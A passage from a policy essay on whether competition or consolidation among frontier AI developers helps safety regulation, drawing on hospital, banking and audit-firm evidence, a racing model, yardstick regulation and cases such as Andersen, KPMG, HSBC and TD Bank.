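English hospitals seem to show the opposite. From January 2006, patients who needed planned treatment could choose their hospital, and the government paid a fixed price for each treatment, so a hospital could attract patients only by being better or more convenient. *Does Hospital Competition Save Lives?* (Cooper, Gibbons, Jones and McGuire, 2011) compared areas with many hospitals within reach to areas with few, before and after the change. Afterwards, the death rate among heart attack patients fell about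 0.3 percentage points a year faster where competition was one standard deviation higher, roughly the difference between a typical area and a fairly competitive one. *Death by Market Power* (Gaynor, Moreno-Serra and Propper, 2013) used a similar method and also found that competition saved lives, without raising costs.

Allyson Pollock and other critics replied in The Lancet that heart attack patients go to hospital by ambulance and rarely choose where. The economists answered that heart attack deaths reflect how well a whole hospital is run, and that managers who had to compete for planned operations would improve everything. Later evidence makes that answer less convincing. Moscelli, Gravelle and Siciliani (2021) found that, among patients who could choose their hospital, the reform increased emergency readmissions after hip and knee replacements in areas with more competition.

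An earlier reform had a clearer result. In the 1990s, English hospitals competed on price for contracts with the health authorities and doctors who bought care for patients. *Competition and Quality* (Propper, Burgess and Gossage, 2008) found that this shortened waiting times but raised deaths from heart attacks. Buyers could see waiting times, but nobody published hospitals' death rates until 1999, so hospitals apparently focused on shortening waits and neglected death rates.

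Together, these studies suggest that rivalry helps safety when buyers can tell how safe a product is and would suffer if it were unsafe. Only the first condition held in New York, where drivers could easily tell which garages were lenient but had no reason to prefer a strict one.

AI meets these conditions only for some dangers. A company whose coding model deletes its files will notice and may change supplier, so competition should make models less likely to delete files. Few customers can tell whether a model would help someone build a biological weapon, and the victims would mostly be other people. Customers may even prefer a model that refuses less, as drivers prefer a lenient garage. Published tests would help customers who care about the danger, but only regulation or liability can give the others a reason to care.

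The New York study applies even more directly to the outside auditors that developers choose under the White House accord. If several audit firms compete for this work, a strict one could lose clients, as a strict garage does. More auditors would then make audits more lenient, unless someone other than the developer chose the auditor.

### Would domestic mergers end the race?

A merger between American developers would remove one competitor from the race but leave the Chinese ones. The racing model can show when this matters. Armstrong and his colleagues give every pair of teams the same hostility, but they mention that it could vary. If it does, each rival puts its own limit of D/e on how careful the leader can be, and the leader is bound by the lowest one.

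Suppose that an American leader is 0.1 ahead of a second American developer with a hostility of 0.25, and 0.3 ahead of a Chinese developer with a hostility of 0.6. The limits are 0.1/0.25 = 0.4 and 0.3/0.6 = 0.5, so the leader chooses the lower of the two, a safety level of 0.4. If the two American developers merge and the lead over the Chinese one stays the same, safety rises to 0.5. But if officials justify the merger as a way to defeat China, and this raises the Chinese developer's hostility to 1, the limit falls to 0.3 and the race becomes more dangerous than it was before the merger. If the Chinese developer had already set the lower limit, the merger alone would not have changed the safety level.

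A merger could still help by increasing the lead, since the combined company would have more researchers and chips. But an article in Lawfare argues that AI knowledge spreads so quickly through copying and distillation that racing ahead often speeds up competitors. Chinese developers have stayed within months of American ones despite having far less money, which supports this. A larger American company might therefore move faster without increasing its lead.

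How foreign developers would respond is uncertain. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) presents a model in which rivals release their systems early no matter how large the shared disaster would be. If a foreign rival will take the risk anyway, holding back does not protect a country from the consequences. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that the rival's choice is not fixed, because racing makes opponents more likely to race. Fudenberg and Koh think their results on restraint might also apply to the United States and China. But restraint would depend on each country being able to see what the other was doing, and governments hide military technology from each other.

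Merging all the American developers would also leave no domestic equal to test the merged developer's models, a drawback not included in the racing model. OpenAI and Anthropic could test each other's models because they had comparable skills and enough trust to share access. Chinese competitors would still have a motive to publicise the merged developer's faults, but American customers and officials might not believe them.

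## Are fewer firms easier to supervise?

If all the American frontier developers merged, officials would have only one company to watch. Supervisors have to find the companies, learn what they know, judge whether their precautions are good enough, and punish violations. Fewer companies are easier to find and inspect, but it is harder to judge their precautions and punish them.

### Finding developers and learning what they know

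Frontier developers are already easy to find because they advertise their models and use computing capacity on a scale that is hard to hide. People who download an open-weight model and strip out its safeguards are hard to find, and a merger of large developers would not reduce their number.

Fewer developers might be easier to protect from thieves. If thieves had a 5% chance each year of stealing any one developer's model weights, their chance of succeeding at least once in a year would be about 23% with five developers and 10% with two. But a merged company would probably keep most of the data centres it inherited, so there might be nearly as many sites to guard. A successful thief would also get the work of a larger company.

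Agreements are simpler with fewer parties. Each developer may need to check on every other, which means ten pairs among five developers but only one between two. The number of parties matters most for a demanding agreement, such as a joint slowdown. Five developers could still agree to the White House accord, which committed them to much less.

Research on banks gives the best evidence on the cost of inspection. Eisenbach, Lucca and Townsend (2021), in *Resource Allocation in Bank Supervision*, studied how many hours Federal Reserve staff spent on each bank. Supervisors spend more time on banks that are already in trouble, so to measure the effect of those hours, the researchers used differences that had little to do with a bank's own condition. For example, a bank got less attention when other banks in its district needed more.

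They estimated that doubling the hours spent supervising a bank cut the chance that it would fail or get a failing rating in the following year by 2.3 percentage points, from an average of 5.3%. They found that a bank 10% larger needs only about 6% more supervision. By that estimate, supervising one bank formed from two equal ones takes about a quarter less work than supervising the two separately.

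The Federal Reserve did not keep this saving, because its staff worried more about trouble at large banks and spent hours on each bank in proportion to its size. After the financial crisis of 2007 to 2009, it increased its supervisory staff by about half but roughly halved the share of their time that went to smaller banks. Eisenbach and his colleagues estimate that this shift increased risk at small banks by more than it reduced risk at large ones. The shift could still have been wise, because the failure of a large bank does more damage.

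Hirtle, Kovner and Plosser (2016), in *The Impact of Supervision on Bank Performance*, also tested the value of closer supervision, by comparing similar banks in different Federal Reserve districts. Supervisors pay extra attention to the largest banks in each district, so a bank may get more attention than a similar bank elsewhere just because the other banks in its district are smaller. The closely supervised banks had 15% to 25% lower rates of bad loans than their matches, and they were no less profitable and grew no more slowly.

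These two studies came mostly from economists who worked for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, which supervises banks itself. They measured the quantity of supervision but could not measure its quality. Still, they used different methods and both found that attention helps. A merger has a real benefit if it lets the same staff supervise each company more closely.

Supervisors also learn from watching several companies. Hirtle and her colleagues suggest that bank supervisors can pick up good practices at one bank and pass them on to others. If one AI developer tells an official that a safety test is impossible, the official can ask a rival's engineers whether that is true. Officials can also recruit from several employers. If there were only one developer, nearly every expert on frontier models would have worked there or might hope to.

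### Yardstick comparison

An inspector who knows exactly what a company does may still not know whether it could do better. Regulators have long had this problem with monopolies such as water companies. If a regulator sets the price to cover the company's costs, the company has little reason to reduce them. To solve this, the economist Andrei Shleifer proposed in 1985 that the price each company receives should depend on the costs of similar companies. Judging one company by the performance of others like it is called yardstick comparison.

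Suppose three water companies serve three towns and each spends $10 a month per household. The regulator lets each company charge the average cost of the other two, so at first they all charge $10. If one company cuts its cost to $7, it can still charge $10 and keep the $3 difference. The other two may now charge only $8.50, the average of $7 and $10, so they lose $1.50 per household until they cut their costs too. Once all three have cut their costs to $7, their prices fall to $7 and households get the whole saving.

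*A Theory of Yardstick Competition* (Shleifer, 1985) describes a regulatory scheme in which each company cuts its costs by the amount best for society. The scheme also works for companies that differ, if the regulator can observe the differences. Shleifer pointed out that Medicare, the public health insurance programme for older Americans, paid hospitals in a very similar way.

The three water companies do not compete for customers, because each is the only supplier in its town. If two of them merged, households would have no less choice than before, but the regulator would have one fewer company to compare. The same could happen in AI if a developer that sells mainly to businesses merged with one that serves mainly consumers. Antitrust officials might find little overlap between the two, but a safety regulator would have one fewer company to learn from.

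A safety regulator could use other developers' results as a yardstick without setting prices. Suppose that three developers' models block 98%, 96% and 80% of dangerous requests in the same test. The regulator could tell the third developer to reach 97%, the average of the other two. If the third were the only developer, it could claim that nobody can do better than 80%, and the regulator would have trouble disproving it.

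Comparing developers works less well for safety than for costs. Accountants can measure costs every year, but catastrophes are rare, so the regulator must rely on tests, which developers may learn to pass without becoming safer. If all the developers use the same flawed method, they will look equally good. It is also easier for two or three companies than for many to agree, openly or tacitly, not to try very hard. Foreign models can provide extra comparisons, as DeepSeek's did for American testers, but a foreign developer doesn't have to open its records to an American inspector.

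### Capture and lobbying

A regulator that can see a problem may still be unwilling to act. The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries often seek regulation because it can keep out competitors, and that it generally ends up benefiting them. Later writers on regulatory capture added that officials may hope for jobs in the industry, depend on it for information, or come to see problems the way it does.

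When an industry has fewer companies, each one has more to gain from lobbying. Suppose a weaker rule would save an industry $600 million a year. With six equal companies, each would save $100 million and would prefer that the other five pay for the lobbying. With two equal companies, each would save $300 million, so either might pay for the lobbying alone. Two companies can also agree more easily on what to ask for.

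Sitaraman argued that when there are more companies, some are likely to lobby against the others. A dissenting company can tell officials what is wrong with its competitors' arguments, which is useful even if its motives are selfish. But having many companies does not guarantee that officials will avoid capture. Farmers and doctors number in the hundreds of thousands, and their associations are among the most effective lobbies in Washington.

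### An illustration with sixty inspectors

An invented example shows how closer inspection and reluctance to punish can cancel each other out. Sixty inspectors supervise a country's AI developers. Six equal firms would get ten inspectors each, and two would get thirty each. If each inspector has a 5% chance of discovering a serious violation, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or 40%, with ten inspectors and 1 − 0.95³⁰, or 79%, with thirty.

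Officials then decide whether to halt the firm until it fixes the problem. Halting one firm removes a sixth of the country's capacity if there are six firms, and half if there are two. If halting the whole industry would cost $120 billion, halting one firm would cost $20 billion with six firms and $60 billion with two. Suppose that the harm from a violation is equally likely to be any amount from zero to $100 billion, and that officials halt a firm only if the harm would be greater than the cost. They will then halt it in 80% of cases if there are six firms, but only 40% if there are two.

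| | Six firms | Two firms |
|---|---|---|
| Inspectors per firm | 10 | 30 |
| Chance of discovering a violation | 40% | 79% |
| Cost of halting one firm | $20 billion | $60 billion |
| Chance that officials act on a discovery | 80% | 40% |
| Chance that a violation leads to a halt | 32% | 31% |
| The same, if halting the industry costs $180 billion | 28% | 8% |

With two firms, inspectors are nearly twice as likely to discover a violation, but officials are half as likely to act, so the chance of a halt is almost the same. The last row shows the possible effect of national security framing. If officials also count the danger of falling behind a rival country, halting the industry might seem to cost $180 billion instead of $120 billion. That hardly changes the chance of a halt with six firms, but nearly eliminates it with two. A firm that understood this would have less reason to obey the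 rules.

Other assumptions would change the result. The example treats a firm three times as large as no harder to inspect. If AI firms are like the banks that Eisenbach and his colleagues studied, thirty inspectors at the larger firm do the work of only about fifteen at a smaller one, and the chance of a halt with two firms falls from 31% to about 22%. But a violation at a larger firm may do more harm, though this assumption fits accidents better than deliberate misuse. If a violation could do up to $300 billion of harm, officials would act in 80% of cases, and the chance of a halt would rise to 63%.

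### Audit firms after Arthur Andersen

Something like the two-firm problem arose among the accounting firms that audit large companies. Mergers had reduced the eight largest firms of the 1980s to five by 2000. One of the five, Arthur Andersen, audited Enron, an energy company that collapsed in 2001 in an accounting scandal. Andersen had destroyed documents about Enron. Brickey (2003), in *Andersen's Fall from Grace*, recounts that the firm and the Justice Department failed to agree on a plea, and the department charged the firm with obstruction of justice.

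Many of Andersen's clients left before a jury convicted the firm in 2002, and it dissolved that year. The Supreme Court later overturned the conviction, too late to save the firm, because the judge had not properly explained the law to the jury, according to O'Connell and Patry in *Andersen v. U.S*.

Prosecutors soon faced a similar choice about KPMG, one of the four large firms that remained. KPMG had helped wealthy clients evade taxes by creating more than $11 billion in false losses, and earned at least $115 million in fees. In August 2005 the Justice Department charged the firm with conspiracy but agreed to defer the prosecution. KPMG had to pay $456 million, about four times those fees, and accept an outside monitor. Prosecutors also charged nine individuals, including six former partners and the firm's former deputy chairman, according to the IRS's *KPMG to Pay $456 Million for Criminal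 Violations* (2005).

Attorney General Alberto Gonzales explained the leniency towards KPMG by saying that convicting an organisation can hurt innocent workers and "can even have an impact on the national economy" (*Prepared Remarks of Attorney General Alberto R. Gonzales at the Press Conference*, 2005). The same day, the audit regulator, the PCAOB, said it remained confident in KPMG's audits (*Board Issues Statement Regarding Oversight of KPMG*). KPMG kept its side of the agreement, and a judge dismissed the charge in January 2007 (*U.S. drops criminal case against KPMG*, Los Angeles Times).

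Gonzales did not mention that convicting KPMG might leave only three large audit firms, though he may well have considered it. A convicted firm cannot audit companies registered with the Securities and Exchange Commission, so a conviction would probably have destroyed KPMG as it had destroyed Andersen. Prosecutors had charged Andersen when there were five large firms and spared KPMG when there were four. But they had also just seen a conviction destroy Andersen, which might have made them lenient toward KPMG even if there had been ten large firms.

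Some scholars think prosecutors drew the wrong lesson. Markoff (2012), in *Arthur Andersen and the Myth of the Corporate Death Penalty*, argues that convictions do not usually have such terrible consequences and that the Justice Department should prosecute more companies. Samuel Buell, a legal scholar quoted in Corporate Crime Reporter's *Arthur Andersen Corporate Criminal Liability and the Rise of Deferred and Non*, notes that BP and Siemens survived criminal cases. He adds that the threat of criminal liability would not be credible if prosecutors never risked ruining a company. Most companies, unlike audit firms, can keep selling their products after a conviction.

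Having only four large audit firms did less visible harm in other ways. GAO's *Audits of Public Companies* (2008) found that the four audited 98% of companies with annual revenue above $1 billion. In its survey of a random sample of almost 600 companies, 82% of the large ones said they had three or fewer audit firms to choose from. GAO also compared audit fees across industries from 2000 to 2006. Among the largest companies, fees were about 0.5% higher in industries where the audit market was 10% more concentrated. A new legal requirement to audit companies' internal controls was associated with fees about 45% higher.

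GAO could not measure audit quality directly, but most of the people it interviewed who discussed quality thought it had improved. Some credited the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which Congress passed after the Enron scandal. The act created the audit regulator and required it to inspect the biggest firms every year. This supports the case for fewer firms, since a regulator can manage to inspect a few large firms every year. An important weakness in this evidence is that many of those judging audit quality were the companies that paid for the audits, and a company with something to hide might be happy with a lenient auditor.

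GAO was more worried about losing another firm. It simulated the smallest of the four leaving and its clients moving to other firms as Andersen's had. In the simulation, the Herfindahl-Hirschman index for the whole market rose from 2,300 to about 3,000. Some people had proposed that regulators punish only the responsible partners and spare the firm, but critics told GAO that this would give firms less reason to do good work.

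### Banks too important to punish

Large banks get the closest supervision, but officials have sometimes hesitated to punish them. In 2012 the Justice Department was investigating HSBC, a British bank with a large American business. The bank had let drug traffickers launder at least $881 million and had processed about $660 million in payments that broke American sanctions. The department's money laundering section recommended seeking a guilty plea.

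The most detailed account of what followed is the House Financial Services Committee Republican staff's *Too Big to Jail* (2016), which quotes internal Treasury emails. An American bank regulator said that a guilty plea would require it to consider a hearing on whether to revoke HSBC's US licence. British regulators called HSBC the second most systemically important bank in the world and warned that even the threat of losing the licence "could result in a global financial disaster". George Osborne, Britain's finance minister, also wrote to the head of the Federal Reserve about the danger.

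In November, Attorney General Eric Holder offered HSBC a deferred prosecution agreement instead. The bank admitted its crimes and paid about $1.92 billion, but neither it nor any of its employees faced trial. Holder told the Senate in March 2013 that the size of some banks made it difficult to prosecute them. Two months later he said that people had misconstrued this remark and that "banks are not too big to jail".

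Republican staff wrote the report while investigating a Democratic administration, and the committee never officially adopted it. The Justice Department had not given the committee its own records, so the emails show what warnings the department received but not how much weight Holder gave them. The warnings came with little analysis, and the Treasury said it could not offer a meaningful assessment when the department asked how a prosecution would affect the financial system. Defence officials had likewise predicted that an antitrust ruling would harm Qualcomm's research, but they did not estimate by how much.

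In *The Rise of Bank Prosecutions* (2016), Brandon Garrett, a law professor at the University of Virginia, found only four convictions of banks from 2001 to 2012. In 2015, eighty banks settled criminal cases, although most were Swiss banks in a one-time programme on tax evasion. Several large banks settled repeatedly. UBS, for example, made agreements in 2009, 2011 and 2012, and a subsidiary pleaded guilty in 2013. Standard Chartered paid $674 million over illegal transactions that had earned it almost $7 billion before tax. Prosecutors charged individuals in only 23 of 66 agreements with financial companies.

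Garrett's figures do not prove that banks' importance caused this leniency, because prosecutors also settle with companies of little economic importance to avoid slow and uncertain trials. But he found that the idea of banks being too vital to punish still seemed to influence prosecutors, even when a bank had broken the law before.

Officials have since found ways to convict a bank without closing it. American Banker's *What a Credit Suisse guilty plea means for too big to jail* reports that Credit Suisse pleaded guilty in 2014 and its American branches kept operating. In October 2024 TD Bank, the tenth largest bank in the United States, pleaded guilty to conspiring to launder money. It agreed to pay more than $1.8 billion and to accept a monitor for three years, according to the IRS's *TD Bank pleads guilty to Bank Secrecy Act and money laundering conspiracy* (2024).

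Regulators also limited TD's growth by capping the total assets of its American banks at $434 billion, according to Axios' *TD Bank pleads guilty in DOJ money laundering case* (2024). If the bank takes too long to comply with the law, they can make it cut those assets by up to 7%, or about $30 billion, ASIS's *TD Bank Pled Guilty* reports. Officials can carry out this threat without causing a crisis because customers can keep using their accounts while the bank's owners lose future profits.

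The TD case also shows that inspection achieves little by itself. Federal regulators and the bank's own auditors repeatedly raised concerns about its transaction monitoring for years before anyone imposed a penalty large enough to matter. The monitoring programme still hardly changed between 2014 and 2022, and from 2018 to early 2024 the bank did not monitor 92% of its transactions by value.

### How hard would it be to halt an AI developer?

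By Epoch AI's estimates, halting one of the five leading American developers would idle between 10% and 28% of their combined computing capacity. The lasting loss would probably be smaller. When Andersen collapsed, its clients and many of its staff moved to other firms. OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their chips, so if either had to stop, the owners could rent those chips to someone else. If there were only two developers, however, the halted firm's chips and best researchers would mostly go to the other, which would then be even harder to halt.

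Officials could instead copy the limit on TD's growth. A developer that broke the rules could keep selling its existing models but could not train a more powerful one until it had fixed the problem. Customers would not suddenly lose service, but the penalty would restrict what security officials most want to protect, because they value a developer mainly for its next model. Treating AI as a national security asset could therefore make the most practical penalty for a bank politically difficult to impose on an AI developer.

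The bank cases also show that the number of companies can matter less than their size. The United States has thousands of banks, yet officials feared the consequences of convicting HSBC. An industry with fifty AI developers could have the same problem if one of them ran the software of most hospitals and banks. Officials need another company that could quickly take over a developer's work.

A government's own dependence on a company can also make that company harder to punish. The Pentagon could exclude Anthropic more easily because it had other suppliers. If only one developer had models approved for classified work, security officials might resist halting its work even if twenty others were selling chatbots to the public. Certifying a second supplier would reduce this problem without changing the number of developers. Punishment is still possible despite dependence, as the Federal Aviation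 Administration showed when it limited Boeing's production of the 737 MAX.

No merger policy can control the people who use open-weight models. If the best of these models remain several months behind the frontier, supervising a few developers closely protects the public only temporarily. During that time, officials could warn the operators of power grids and hospitals and help them prepare. Once anyone can download a model with a dangerous capability, halting the company that first developed that capability no longer contains the danger. Merging developers would lengthen the period of protection only if it also slowed the spread of their methods.

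Rules of thumb such as "four competitors are enough" cannot account for these differences. Shleifer's scheme needs at least two companies, and GAO found little visible harm with four large audit firms, but neither result shows how many AI developers a safety regulator needs. The Herfindahl-Hirschman index has the same limitation. It was 2,300 for the audit market in 2006 and is about 2,200 for the five leading AI developers, measured by computing capacity. Yet federal law requires annual inspections of the large audit firms and none of the AI developers. The index also counts Google and Anthropic as separate companies, although Anthropic rents computers from Google.
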